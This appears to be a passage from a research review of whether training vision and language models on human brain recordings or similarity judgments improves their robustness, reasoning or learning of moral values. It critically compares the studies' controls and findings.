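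All seven classifiers resisted adversarial attacks better than the controls, and later areas generally helped more. V1 and the next area, V2, gave the smallest gains. V4, an intermediate area, gave a larger gain, three later areas gave still larger ones, and the temporal-occipital area (TO), towards the side of the brain, gave the largest. The order was the same across several types of attack and similar in three other people. Classifiers trained on random targets, or on responses to the wrong pictures, were about as easy to fool as an ordinary classifier.

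The classifiers trained on later areas also relied more on shape. Given a picture with the outline of a llama and the texture of broccoli, they were more likely than the others to classify it as a llama. This resembles how people recognise objects, and it may help the classifiers resist adversarial changes, which often look like slight disturbances of texture.

These results make it less likely that pixel similarity explains all of the gains, since pixel similarity should matter most in V1, where the gains were smallest. However, the fMRI recordings from TO were less noisy than those from the other areas, and the network that predicted TO was more accurate. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why TO produced the largest gains. TO is also better known for responding to motion than for recognising objects, so this result is a little surprising if the gains reflect progress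 towards object recognition.

The study did not include a pixel-similarity control either. Its targets came from networks trained to predict brain responses from photographs, which might have learned useful visual features that another training task could also have taught them. A fair comparison would replace the fMRI data with an equally predictable signal unrelated to the brain.

In a follow-up, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a preference for coarse patterns could explain the gains in higher areas, as it might in V1. They found that the more robust classifiers did rely more on coarse patterns, with a correlation of 0.87. They then directly trained new classifiers to rely on coarse patterns by scrambling finer detail in some training pictures. This changed what the classifiers relied on much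 more than the fMRI training had, but made them only slightly more robust. The gains in higher areas therefore seem to involve more than a preference for coarse patterns.

Results with monkeys are less encouraging. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, trained a small network on macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT, separately and together. They tested it on 19 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as fog and heavy compression, but not on adversarial attacks. With the same type of loss as Pirlot and colleagues used, training on IT alone helped with two kinds of damage, while training on V1, V4 or all three areas together brought no significant improvement. With all three areas, one alternative loss helped with four kinds and another with one.

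With Pirlot and colleagues' type of loss, networks trained on real recordings from all three areas were much more robust than those trained on shuffled recordings, but not significantly more robust than a network trained without neural data. The shuffled recordings had evidently made the network less robust, so a comparison with them alone would have suggested a benefit that didn't exist.

Jain and colleagues note that these disappointing results do not contradict those of Dapello and colleagues, who used a deeper network, a different loss and simpler pictures. Jain and colleagues also trained on the recordings directly, and they suggest using a model of the neurons to produce more training data, as Li and colleagues did. Safarani and colleagues took that approach in 2021 with V1 recordings from monkeys, and their network became more robust to nine of 14 kinds of image distortion.

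Copying IT may also add little robustness to networks that are already adversarially trained. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) measured how sensitive individual sites in monkey IT are to tiny changes in an image, and its title suggests that these sites may be no more robust than such networks. Networks also don't need to become more brain-like to gain this robustness. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks are no more similar to monkey V4 and IT than ordinary networks are, although *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* found that they predict V1 better.

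Even if higher areas contain something useful that pixels do not, a model may not need detailed recordings to learn it. In their follow-up, Shao and colleagues report that giving networks only the coarse structure of human representations reproduces the pattern of robustness gains. Similarity judgments also capture coarse structure and are much easier to collect than fMRI. Researchers could test this by training three copies of the same network, one each on fMRI from higher areas, similarity judgments and pixel similarities, then running the same attacks on all three.

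## Experiments that fit language models to brain scans

Language models are more promising than image classifiers for testing whether brain data affects a model's values, because people learn, state and argue about many of their values in language. Several groups have fine-tuned language models on fMRI recordings of people reading or listening to stories, and one has used recordings of people solving logic problems. The experiments below measured how well the models predicted brain activity, how well they performed tasks, or both, but none measured the models' values.

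### How brain-tuning works

The term brain-tuning comes from Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. They used recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 podcast stories, 6.4 hours in total, while a scanner took an image of their brain every two seconds. Each image consists of voxels, which are small cubes of brain tissue. The procedure has four steps:

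1. The speech model processes the same audio in overlapping windows of 16 seconds.
2. The researchers allow for the delay in the blood response by modelling it over a period of ten seconds.
3. An added layer averages the model's activity over the window and maps the average to a predicted response at each voxel.
4. Training changes both the added layer and the model's own weights to reduce the error:

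loss = Σ_v (predicted response at voxel v − recorded response at voxel v)²

Suppose the model's prediction for one voxel is 0.4 and the recorded response is 1.0, which adds 0.36 to the loss. If the prediction would have been closer to 1.0 had the model responded more strongly to some feature of the speech, training adjusts the model's weights to strengthen its response to that feature. Measuring neural predictivity uses a similar map from model to brain but does not change the model's weights.

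Moussa and colleagues used only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person, mostly in regions that process language. They tuned a separate copy of the model for each person. They ended training when predictions for two withheld stories stopped improving, because a model with about 90 million weights can easily memorise a few hours of scans.

### Gains on language tasks

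The approach goes back to Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe's *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, to predict brain recordings of nine people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* at two words per second. BERT predicted each brain image from the 20 words the person had just read.

The fine-tuned BERT predicted brain activity better than a version with frozen weights, in which only the added layer had learned from the scans. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on one participant and then froze it, it also predicted the other participants' activity better than the original BERT did. Adding MEG recordings helped with some participants but not others.

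Fine-tuning did not harm BERT's performance on standard language tasks, but the researchers did not claim that it helped. In a published NeurIPS review (2019), a reviewer pointed out that the 20-word inputs ignored sentence boundaries, unlike BERT's original training text. Any change in BERT's performance could therefore have come from the inputs rather than the brain data. Fine-tuning on the same inputs with mismatched scans would separate the two effects.

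Moussa and colleagues included this control. They brain-tuned three speech models: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound. Brain-tuning improved predictions of activity in language regions by about 30% in the first two models, but not significantly in Whisper. It did not improve predictions for the primary auditory cortex in any of the three. Moussa and Toneva (2025) found in a follow-up, *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, that the improvement was substantial in the models' late layers, which normally contain little information about meaning.

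The brain-tuned models also did better on five of six types of speech task, including transcribing speech and identifying words. The exception was recognising emotions, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The brain-tuned models beat both the original models and models tuned on mismatched scans, which generally did worse than the originals. They also generally beat models trained to reproduce the activity of a speech model about nine times their size. These comparisons are tougher than those in most of the vision studies.

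In another control, the researchers trained the speech models to reproduce the activity of text models (GPT-2 and Llama 2). This improved performance on two tasks, the same two that brain-tuning helped most. The scans may therefore have given the speech models information about word meaning that text models already contain. If so, brain-tuning should help text models less.

The results for text models are consistent with this. In *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models* (Negi, Oota and Deniz, 2025), six native Chinese speakers fluent in English read 11 stories in both languages. The researchers used seven of the stories to fine-tune an English and a Chinese version of BERT. The English model's scores rose on nine of ten English measures, but four of the gains were 0.2 points or less, and the largest was 2.4. The paper reports that the Chinese model improved on six of seven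 Chinese tasks, but two of those six scores had not changed. It also reports that the benefits extended to the other language, but the English model's scores rose on two Chinese tasks, stayed the same on two and fell on three.

The full study, *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025), added models that had been multilingual from the start. After fine-tuning, these improved on eight of nine English tasks and all seven Chinese ones when the test language matched the language of the scans. About 70% of the voxels that respond to meaning were easier to predict from a fine-tuned model than from the original. Negi and colleagues also found gains in two of three tests in German, French and Spanish, languages the participants did not speak fluently. Recordings of bilingual people helped more than recordings of monolingual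 people in six of seven comparisons, which suggests the brain data mattered. But counting wins gives a gain of 0.04 points the same weight as a gain of 2.4 points.

### Removing the match with the brain

If matching the brain helps a language model, removing the match should harm it. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* with BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using scans of people reading the *Harry Potter* chapter or podcast stories.

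As in brain-tuning, an added layer learned to predict the scans from the model's activity. But the researchers reversed the sign of the correction before it reached the model's own weights. The layer therefore got better at finding information about brain activity, while the model learned to remove that information. To preserve the model's language abilities, they also continued to train it to predict words:

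total loss = 0.1 × word-prediction loss + 10 × brain-prediction loss

Merlin and Toneva trained a control model on the same text with the same procedure, but shuffled the order of the brain images so that training would not push the model to discard information about real brain activity. They compared the two models only for participants where the match with the brain had fallen significantly and word prediction had not differed significantly. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, this left six of eight participants.

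They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. Overall, the control models won significantly more often than the misaligned ones. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the podcast scans, where the procedure had removed less of the match.

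Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but a narrower reading seems safer. The experiment shows that models use some of the information that is also present in brain activity, but they may not need brain data to learn it. Language regions respond to meaning and grammar, so removing the information a model can use to predict their activity probably also removes some information about meaning and grammar. Doing the same for any other signal that depends on meaning and grammar, such as the activity of a different language model, might cause the same damage.

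The researchers also brain-tuned the same models in the ordinary way. These versions beat the control models in every setting but did not always beat the original models, so some of their advantage over the controls probably arose because training had made the controls worse.

### Steering answers to logic problems

In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) tried to correct language models' mistakes using fMRI recordings of people solving deduction problems. Unlike listening to a story, solving a deduction problem involves a right answer.

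The recordings came from a public dataset of 17 adults, ten of whom remained after exclusions for missing data, low accuracy or a scan that could not be processed well. They judged whether conclusions followed from three premises in 70 problems. About half the problems were about categories ("All blons are pink", "Ken is a blon") and the rest were about orderings ("Ned is slower than Max"). The researchers had removed two ordering problems because they were contradictory. The participants answered 86.4% of the problems correctly on average. The ten language models, which had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, scored between 71.4% and 97.1%.

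Xiao and colleagues first measured how well the models predicted activity in brain regions involved in deduction. The models reached about 76% of the noise ceiling across all the problems, but only about 27% within each type of problem. Most of the higher score arose because both brains and models represent the two types of problem differently, which is weak evidence about whether they reason alike.

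To steer a model, the researchers fitted a linear map W from its activity r to a participant's recorded response v, separately for each layer and type of problem. For a problem that the model got wrong and the participant got right, they calculated how to change r so that Wr would be more similar to v. They usually measured similarity with a cosine, but the calculation is easier to follow with squared error, which they also tried:

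direction = Wᵀ(v − Wr)

Suppose the model has two features, both equal to 1, and W predicts a voxel's response as twice the first minus the second, which gives 1. If the recorded response is 3, the error is 2 and the direction is (4, −2), so the researchers would increase the first feature and decrease the second by half as much.

They repeated this in the model's middle layers for up to 200 small steps, limiting how far the model's activity could move. They checked the model's answer every five steps and stopped if it was correct. They counted a problem as solved if recordings from any of the ten participants led to the correct answer.

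This corrected every mistake in the six models that had made mistakes on both types of problem. Xiao and colleagues compared it with two baselines. One used the same procedure with random numbers in place of the scans, and the other pushed the model's activity in random directions. Both corrected fewer mistakes, especially when the allowed change was small. Scans of deduction regions also worked better than scans of language regions or of regions that respond to demanding tasks in general.

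A 100% success rate is less impressive than it sounds because each problem has only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer makes it right. With a single participant's recordings, the procedure corrected between 52% and 86% of the eligible mistakes. When the researchers applied a similar procedure to problems that the models had already solved, as many as 38% of the answers became wrong, depending on how far the activity could move. So the procedure seems more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. However, the second test used fewer steps, and models probably have less confidence in their wrong answers, which makes those answers easier to change.

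Xiao and colleagues then averaged the successful directions and applied the average to new problems. This improved accuracy in four of the six models, while random directions did not. Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B did not improve. The researchers attribute this to having too few mistakes to compute a reliable average and to the general instability of steering.

They also made the changes permanent by fine-tuning the models towards the corrected activity. This helped with new problems of the same types, including ones with more premises. For most models it also helped with propositional logic ("If P then Q"), which was not in the scanner task. The exceptions were two Qwen models, one of which had started below chance and the other close to a perfect score.

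The most useful comparison is between training all ten models on the correct answers to the 70 problems with and without an additional loss term based on the scans. Adding the scans raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with a range of 0.5 to 6.4. This average is a better guide to what the scans contribute than the paper's headline gain of up to 13 points. The headline figure comes from Mistral-7B on propositional logic, where the best of five runs with the scans scored 83.7% and the best of five without them scored 70.5%.

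### How the answer key enters the method

Xiao and colleagues describe their steering directions as requiring no labels from language behaviour. The formula for a direction contains none, but the researchers needed the correct answers to choose problems that the model had got wrong and the participant had got right. They also used the answers to decide when to stop, and they averaged only the changes that had produced a correct answer.

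This matters most for the transfer test. If a model answers "False" too often, most of its mistakes will be on true conclusions, so the successful directions will mostly push it towards "True". Their average could then improve its accuracy on new problems without containing anything about logic. The random directions in this test were not selected for correcting answers, so they could not pick up the same bias. A fairer baseline would average only the directions from random signals that had also corrected a mistake.

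The comparison between training with and without scans is less vulnerable, because both versions learned from the correct answers. Xiao and colleagues also tried replacing the scans with random signals. These produced some improvement, but the scans produced significantly more, which is the best evidence in the study that the recordings themselves contributed something.

The recordings could still contain the answers in another form. Participants pressed one of two buttons, and the chosen brain regions include the precentral gyrus, which controls movement. Because the researchers used only problems that the participant had answered correctly, activity related to the button press might reveal the right answer. When the researchers replaced the scans with a simple code for the correct answer, the code helped no more than random signals did, which makes button-press activity less likely to be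 the whole explanation. But a two-value code is very different from a pattern across many voxels, so the test may not be equivalent.

A second dataset, from 20 people who compared the shapes and textures of images, gave similar results. The researchers described the images to the models in words. Steering corrected about 80% of mistakes, and adding the scans to ordinary training again helped. Here too, the researchers chose participants and problems for training according to whether steering had worked.

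A computer can generate as many logic problems with correct answers as a developer wants, so they are a cheaper source of training data than brain scans. Xiao and colleagues added up to 192 generated problems to Mistral-7B's training and found that the scans still helped. They tested this on only one model, and 192 problems is very few for language model training.

### Brain networks as a plan for expert modules

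Brain data can also determine how researchers divide up a model. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, added seven small "expert" modules to models that process video, sound and text. Each expert corresponds to one of seven large networks in a standard map of the human cortex, such as the visual network. A gate decides how much each expert contributes:

new activity = frozen model's output + 4 × Σ_k g_k B_k A_k h

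Here h is the activity entering the layer, and g_k is the gate's weight for expert k. The matrix A_k picks out the features that the expert uses, and B_k turns them into a correction.

The brain data came from four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. The researchers divided the episodes into eight-second clips and labelled each clip with the brain network that was most active relative to its usual level. For each clip, an AI model then wrote a question that required an ability associated with that network. The researchers trained each expert only on its own network's questions, then froze A_k and trained the rest of the module on other tasks.

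The scans therefore supplied little more than one of seven labels for each clip, and the labels were noisy. When the researchers split the four participants into two pairs and labelled the clips separately for each pair, the labels matched on 35% of clips, compared with 14% expected by chance. All four participants agreed on only 6%.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on five public benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, by an average of 6.4 points. The brain-based experts beat randomly initialised experts of the same size in 14 combinations and tied in the other, with an average advantage of 3.3 points.

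However, the random experts had not trained on the *Friends* questions, so any advantage the brain-based experts had may come from that extra training rather than from the brain-based grouping. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training experts on the same questions grouped at random or by cognitive ability, which would show whether grouping them by brain network matters.

The gate normally receives a prediction of how active each brain network would be. When the researchers shuffled which expert each network's prediction was matched to, the brain-based experts still beat the random ones by 1.9 to 7.3 points in all five combinations they tested. Restoring the correct matches added little in most cases, so most of the advantage on the public benchmarks came from what the experts had learned earlier.

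The real map did somewhat better on the *Friends* questions. It scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than a version that assigned each network to the wrong expert, although the difference was not significant for one of the three models. In another model, it scored higher than all 20 random maps. But these models had trained on the same questions, so the result doesn't show that the real map helps with new ones.

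Researchers can also make a model more like a particular brain region without any brain data. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) created experts in six areas, including social and numerical thinking, by fine-tuning language models on relevant text or prompting them to focus on the subject. They then tested whether each expert was the best at predicting activity in the matching brain regions, such as the social expert in regions associated with social thinking. In all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, the matching experts' average rank was better than chance, and the result was statistically significant in 12.

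The models' average ability to predict the whole brain hardly changed. A prompt can therefore change which brain regions a model matches without the average score showing it. This makes grouping questions by subject a particularly important control for Zhang and colleagues' experts, because subject labels are much cheaper than brain scans.

### Better predictions, better performance and values

| Study | Brain prediction | Task performance | Values |
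|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | Better | Not harmed | Not measured |
| Moussa and colleagues | Better in two of three models | Better on most speech tasks | Not measured |
| Negi and colleagues | Better | Better on most language tasks | Not measured |
| Merlin and Toneva, match removed | Deliberately made worse | Worse overall | Not measured |
| Xiao and colleagues | No consistent change after fine-tuning | Better on logic problems | Not measured |
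| Zhang and colleagues | Not compared before and after adding experts | Better on audio and video questions | Not measured |
| Sourati and colleagues | Better in matching regions | Tested only to confirm specialisation | Not measured |

Xiao and colleagues' models improved at reasoning, but they did not consistently improve on neural predictivity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts brain activity. This is possible because the researchers targeted the models' mistakes, while neural predictivity is measured across every problem, including ones that people got wrong. A developer who used neural predictivity to judge progress could have missed the improvement.

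Better performance isn't a reliable sign of better values either. Xiao and colleagues suggest applying their method to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, which has its own network in the brain. This would be closer to social behaviour than deduction is, but con artists are also good at it. Recordings of people making moral judgments are more directly relevant, because the people being recorded are judging what is right.

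## Direct tests on moral judgments

Few experiments have tested whether human psychological or neural data helps a model learn what people consider right. The most thorough, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths), used similarity judgments about everyday acts. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans of people judging harmful acts. The similarity judgments helped and the scans did not, but the experiments differ too much to show which signal is better.

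### How a moral judgment carries over to a new case

Wynn and colleagues consider a student who knows how a teacher scores some acts and has to guess the scores of others. The student relies on similarity: if stealing sweets is bad, and shoplifting is a lot like stealing sweets, then shoplifting is probably bad too. They model this with Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method:

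predicted scores = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of known scores, K contains the similarities among the known acts, and K* contains the similarities between the known acts and the new ones. With two known acts that are equally similar to one new act, this becomes

prediction = c_g (y_0 + y_1) / (variance + c_p)

where c_g is the similarity between the new act and each known act, c_p is the similarity between the two known acts, and the variance is an act's similarity to itself. A higher c_p shrinks the prediction because two nearly identical acts provide little more evidence than one.

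Suppose the teacher scores both lying to a friend and refusing to pay a taxi driver at −1. The new act, cheating a customer, has something in common with each. The variance is 1.

| Whose similarities | c_g | c_p | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| A student who misses the link to the new act | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| A student who sees the known acts as too alike | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

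Both students misjudge a similarity by 0.3, but the first student's prediction is off by 0.5 and the second's by only 0.2. In this example, judging how new cases resemble familiar ones matters more than judging how the familiar ones resemble each other.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that this holds for any number of known acts, but their general formula seems to contain a mistake, since it doesn't reduce to the one above when there are two. Redoing the algebra for n known acts gives the same formula with the sum of all n scores in the numerator and (n − 1)c_p in place of c_p. With 25 known acts, all scored −1, and similarities that again lead to a prediction of −1.0, small errors of the two kinds have almost the same effect if every pair is off by the same amount. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect a difference than the paper suggests, although the experiments did find one.

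The argument also compares the student's prediction with the one implied by the teacher's sense of similarity, not with the teacher's actual opinion of the new act. If people's sense of similarity is a poor guide to some judgment, copying it won't help a student predict that judgment.

### Fifty everyday acts

Wynn and colleagues first ran more than 2,300 simulations, in which three learning algorithms chose among invented acts with moral scores between −3 and 3. The researchers gave each algorithm measures of similarity between the acts, corrupted to different degrees. Algorithms with more accurate similarities chose better acts (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75) and fewer immoral ones (−0.70 to −0.80). Those with very inaccurate similarities did worse than a method that ignored similarity. The simulations were almost bound to show a benefit, because the researchers calculated the accurate similarities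 from the same scores that the algorithms had to learn.

The experiments with human data are more informative. They used 50 acts adapted from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions for testing language models. The acts include "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Refuse to pay a taxi after it gives you a ride to work". Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of acts were, giving more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people, 20 per scale, each rated the acts from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales. The paper calls all ten scales values, though some, such as popularity and difficulty, are values only in a loose sense.

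The learning algorithm used similarities from 20 existing language models, including GPT-4 and much simpler ones. These similarities correlated with the human similarity ratings at 0.06 to 0.40. In each of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm chose one of ten acts and received a noisy version of its average human score. It learned from 25 of the acts, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

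The table shows the correlation between a model's agreement with the human similarity ratings and the average score of the acts chosen. The last two columns measure agreement on only some of the pairs.

| Scale | While learning, all pairs | New acts, all pairs | New acts, pairs of learned acts | New acts, pairs of one learned and one new act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
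| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten scales, models whose similarity judgments were more human-like led to better choices among new acts. For those nine, agreement with humans about how new acts resembled learned ones also mattered more than agreement about the learned acts, as the theory predicted.

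The exception was difficulty, where human-like similarities did not help with new acts. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because what people find difficult depends on their abilities. Another possibility is that two acts can be alike in most respects and still differ greatly in difficulty, so similarity does little to predict difficulty.

These correlations are less certain than the paper implies. It reports p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of them, including correlations as low as 0.13, which would be impossible with only 20 data points. The paper presumably counted each model's 100 repeated runs as separate data points, although runs of the same model aren't independent.

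The evidence that human-like similarities make learning safer is also mixed. On six of the ten scales, algorithms with more human-like similarities chose fewer acts scoring below 50 while learning, but they chose more on the other four, including morality and compassion. Wynn and colleagues found that most of the extra bad choices scored just under 50 and that very bad ones became rarer. This is arguably still safer, although counting the acts below 50 would not show it.

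As a control, the researchers rewarded the algorithm for choosing acts with long descriptions. During learning, similarities based on text length earned an average of 80 points on this task, compared with 70 for the human similarities. When the task was to learn morality, text length earned 44 and the human similarities earned 80. The advantage of human similarities therefore depends on the task. But text length is a very weak baseline for moral questions, and this control can't show whether human similarities beat a good representation built without similarity judgments.

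### What the similarity judgments cost

Most of the evidence compares 20 existing models that had not trained on the similarity judgments. Models with more human-like similarities may perform better simply because they are better language models. Wynn and colleagues partly addressed this in an additional experiment by gradually blending each model's similarities with the human ones. Performance improved for every model, which is better evidence that the similarities themselves made the difference.

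However, the blend included human ratings of how similar the new acts were to the learned ones. An assistant in an unfamiliar situation won't have these ratings and would have to predict them. AligNet learned to predict people's odd-one-out answers about pictures, which suggests that this might be possible, but nobody seems to have tried it with moral acts.

The researchers also did not test what the same budget would achieve if spent on preference labels. Participants gave 28,000 similarity ratings. With that many answers, 20 people could each have rated the morality of 1,400 acts, or the same participants could have seen the same pairs and said which act was worse. An algorithm trained on that many direct judgments might not need similarity ratings. The best argument for similarity ratings is that one set can help with many values, while people have to rate honesty and fairness separately.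 Wynn and colleagues did reuse one set for all ten scales, but they did not compare its cost with the cost of direct ratings.

The participants were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The results therefore don't show whether one person's similarity judgments would help a model learn that person's values, which would matter for the personal assistants that Wynn and colleagues have in mind.

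The task was also too easy for chat models, even at the time. When nine of them played it in text, most averaged fewer than one immoral act. The correlation between their agreement with human similarities and their scores was only 0.10. Showing any benefit in a current model would require a much harder test.

### Similarity inside more recent models

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested a related idea on more capable models. They trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to follow one value at a time, then measured how this affected other values. The 66 values came from Anthropic's constitution, and 49 had enough training data for both training methods they compared. Some of the training used preference labels in which one answer clearly fitted the value better.

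Their main measure is the share of the remaining gap that training closes. If a model acts fairly in 60% of test scenarios before it trains on honesty and in 70% afterwards, training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%, so the score is 0.25. If fairness gets worse, the score is negative.

The researchers represented each value as a model's average internal activity during responses that support the value minus the average during responses that oppose it. The similarity of two values' representations predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of up to 0.45 against a ceiling of 0.89. When the researchers used the similarity of the values' written descriptions instead, the correlation was only 0.05.

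This supports part of Wynn and colleagues' theory, that what a model learns about one value spreads to others it represents similarly. It does not show that human-like similarities are better, because Liu and colleagues collected no human similarity judgments. Collecting them would take fairly little work, since 66 values make only 2,145 pairs. If human judgments predicted where a model's training spreads undesirably, developers might be able to use them to correct its representations.

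A model can also treat two acts as similar when people would not. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four language models on 30 moral scenarios. The models' ratings matched people's on the original wording. The study then changed a few words to alter the scenarios' meaning. People consider a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners much less moral than one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, but the models largely rated the two as equally moral. In Wynn and colleagues' formula, the models' c_g for the original and altered scenarios was too high.

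One of the four models was Centaur, whose training data came mostly from games and other laboratory tasks, so its results don't rule out a benefit from training on moral judgments in particular. All four models are now old, and stronger ones may not make the same mistakes.

### Scans of people judging harm

Karpov and colleagues used fMRI recordings that Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013) had analysed in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*. In the main experiment, 23 adults each read 60 short stories during 33 minutes of scanning. Some stories described intentional harm, such as knowingly kicking someone in the face. Others described accidental harm, such as kicking someone without seeing them, and the rest described neutral or disgusting acts. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 4 how much blame the person deserved. Sixteen autistic adults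 did the same task.

Koster-Hale and colleagues examined four brain regions involved in thinking about other people's thoughts. The fine pattern of activity distinguished intentional from accidental harm in only one of them, the right temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the right side of the brain. The difference was small but appeared again in two other groups. Across 29 people from two of the groups, those with more distinct patterns also judged the two kinds of harm more differently, with a correlation of 0.6. The autistic participants' patterns showed no such difference.

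Brown, Dungan and colleagues (2016) later released the scans from the main experiment and the autistic group as *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations*. Karpov and colleagues used a version that another group had reduced from many thousands of voxels to 1,024 regions. They left out the autistic participants. They fine-tuned four models related to BERT, with 108 to 864 million parameters, to predict the scans, to answer ETHICS questions about everyday morality, or both. In all, they ran 450 rounds of fine-tuning.

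The table shows average accuracy on new ETHICS questions, where guessing would give 50%, and neural predictivity before and after fine-tuning on both kinds of data.

| Model | Accuracy, ETHICS labels only | Accuracy, ETHICS labels and scans | Neural predictivity before | Neural predictivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
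| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Adding the scans produced no consistent gain in accuracy, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Without the scans, DeBERTa averaged 64.1% over three runs, but its best run reached 92.3%. In many runs the model evidently learned almost nothing, so an average over so few runs mostly reflects how many of them failed. The experiment would not have detected a gain like the 2.2 points that Xiao and colleagues found when they added scans to training on logic problems.

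Fine-tuning on the scans did not make the models better at predicting new scans, so the researchers never had a more brain-like model whose moral judgments they could test. The experiment shows that this attempt at brain-tuning failed, but it provides little evidence about how successful brain-tuning would affect moral judgments. The models also predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which served as a control, so what they predicted was probably not specific to morality.

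### Why the scans did not help

Too little data is a plausible explanation. Karpov and colleagues got their best accuracy using a single brain image from near the end of each story, which leaves at most 60 examples per person. Everyone read the same stories, so there were also at most 60 different texts. By comparison, Merlin and Toneva used 1,211 brain images per person from a chapter of *Harry Potter* and 4,028 from the podcast stories. But Xiao and colleagues improved their models with scans from only 70 logic problems, although their method also relied heavily on the correct answers.

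The small size of the models is a less convincing explanation. Versions of BERT have benefited from brain-tuning on ordinary stories, so models of this size can learn something from scans. RoBERTa and DeBERTa also exceeded 90% on the ETHICS questions in their best runs, so they could do the moral task. Larger models might still learn more from the same recordings, but nobody seems to have tried this with moral judgments.

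It's also possible that the scans contained no useful signal, although they certainly contained some information about morality. Besides the result on intentions, Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that patterns of brain activity during moral judgment partly reflect whether an act is harmful or impure. But averaging the activity into 1,024 regions probably removed much of the fine detail that distinguishes intentional from accidental harm. Some of the difference may have survived, because the right temporo-parietal junction was also more active overall for accidental harm.

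Even a perfect recording of this signal might not teach a language model much. A model can already learn whether the person meant to cause harm by reading the stories, which include phrases like "you had no idea". Koster-Hale and colleagues also describe activity in this region as one input to a moral judgment, not the judgment itself. The participants' blame ratings record the judgment directly, but Karpov and colleagues did not report whether training on those ratings would have worked better.

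The most likely explanation is that there were too few stories, processing had weakened the signal, and the text already contained the information the signal carried. Better data could test this. *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues, 2026) provides scans of 152 adults from four studies. All of them rated the wrongness of acts in the same standard set of short descriptions, and people in two of the studies also judged photographs. More people would make the average response to each description less noisy, but a language model would still have few different texts to learn from because everyone read the same set.

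Researchers could train one copy of a model on these scans, a second on shuffled scans and a third on the participants' ratings, then test all three on new moral questions. If the real scans helped no more than the ratings did, there would be little reason to pay for scanning. The scans are public, but the participants' consent may not cover this use.

### Training on moral choices

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on recordings of people making moral judgments and then tested its values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, argues that alignment research has made too little use of moral psychology in training and evaluation. Kirgis compared models with a nationally representative survey and found that more capable models differed more from people in the moral concerns they relied on.

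Behavioural data has worked better. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned four open language models on people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The training set contained 30 choices from each of 132 people, or 3,960 in total, and the test set contained ten more from each.

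| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 74% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58% | 77% |
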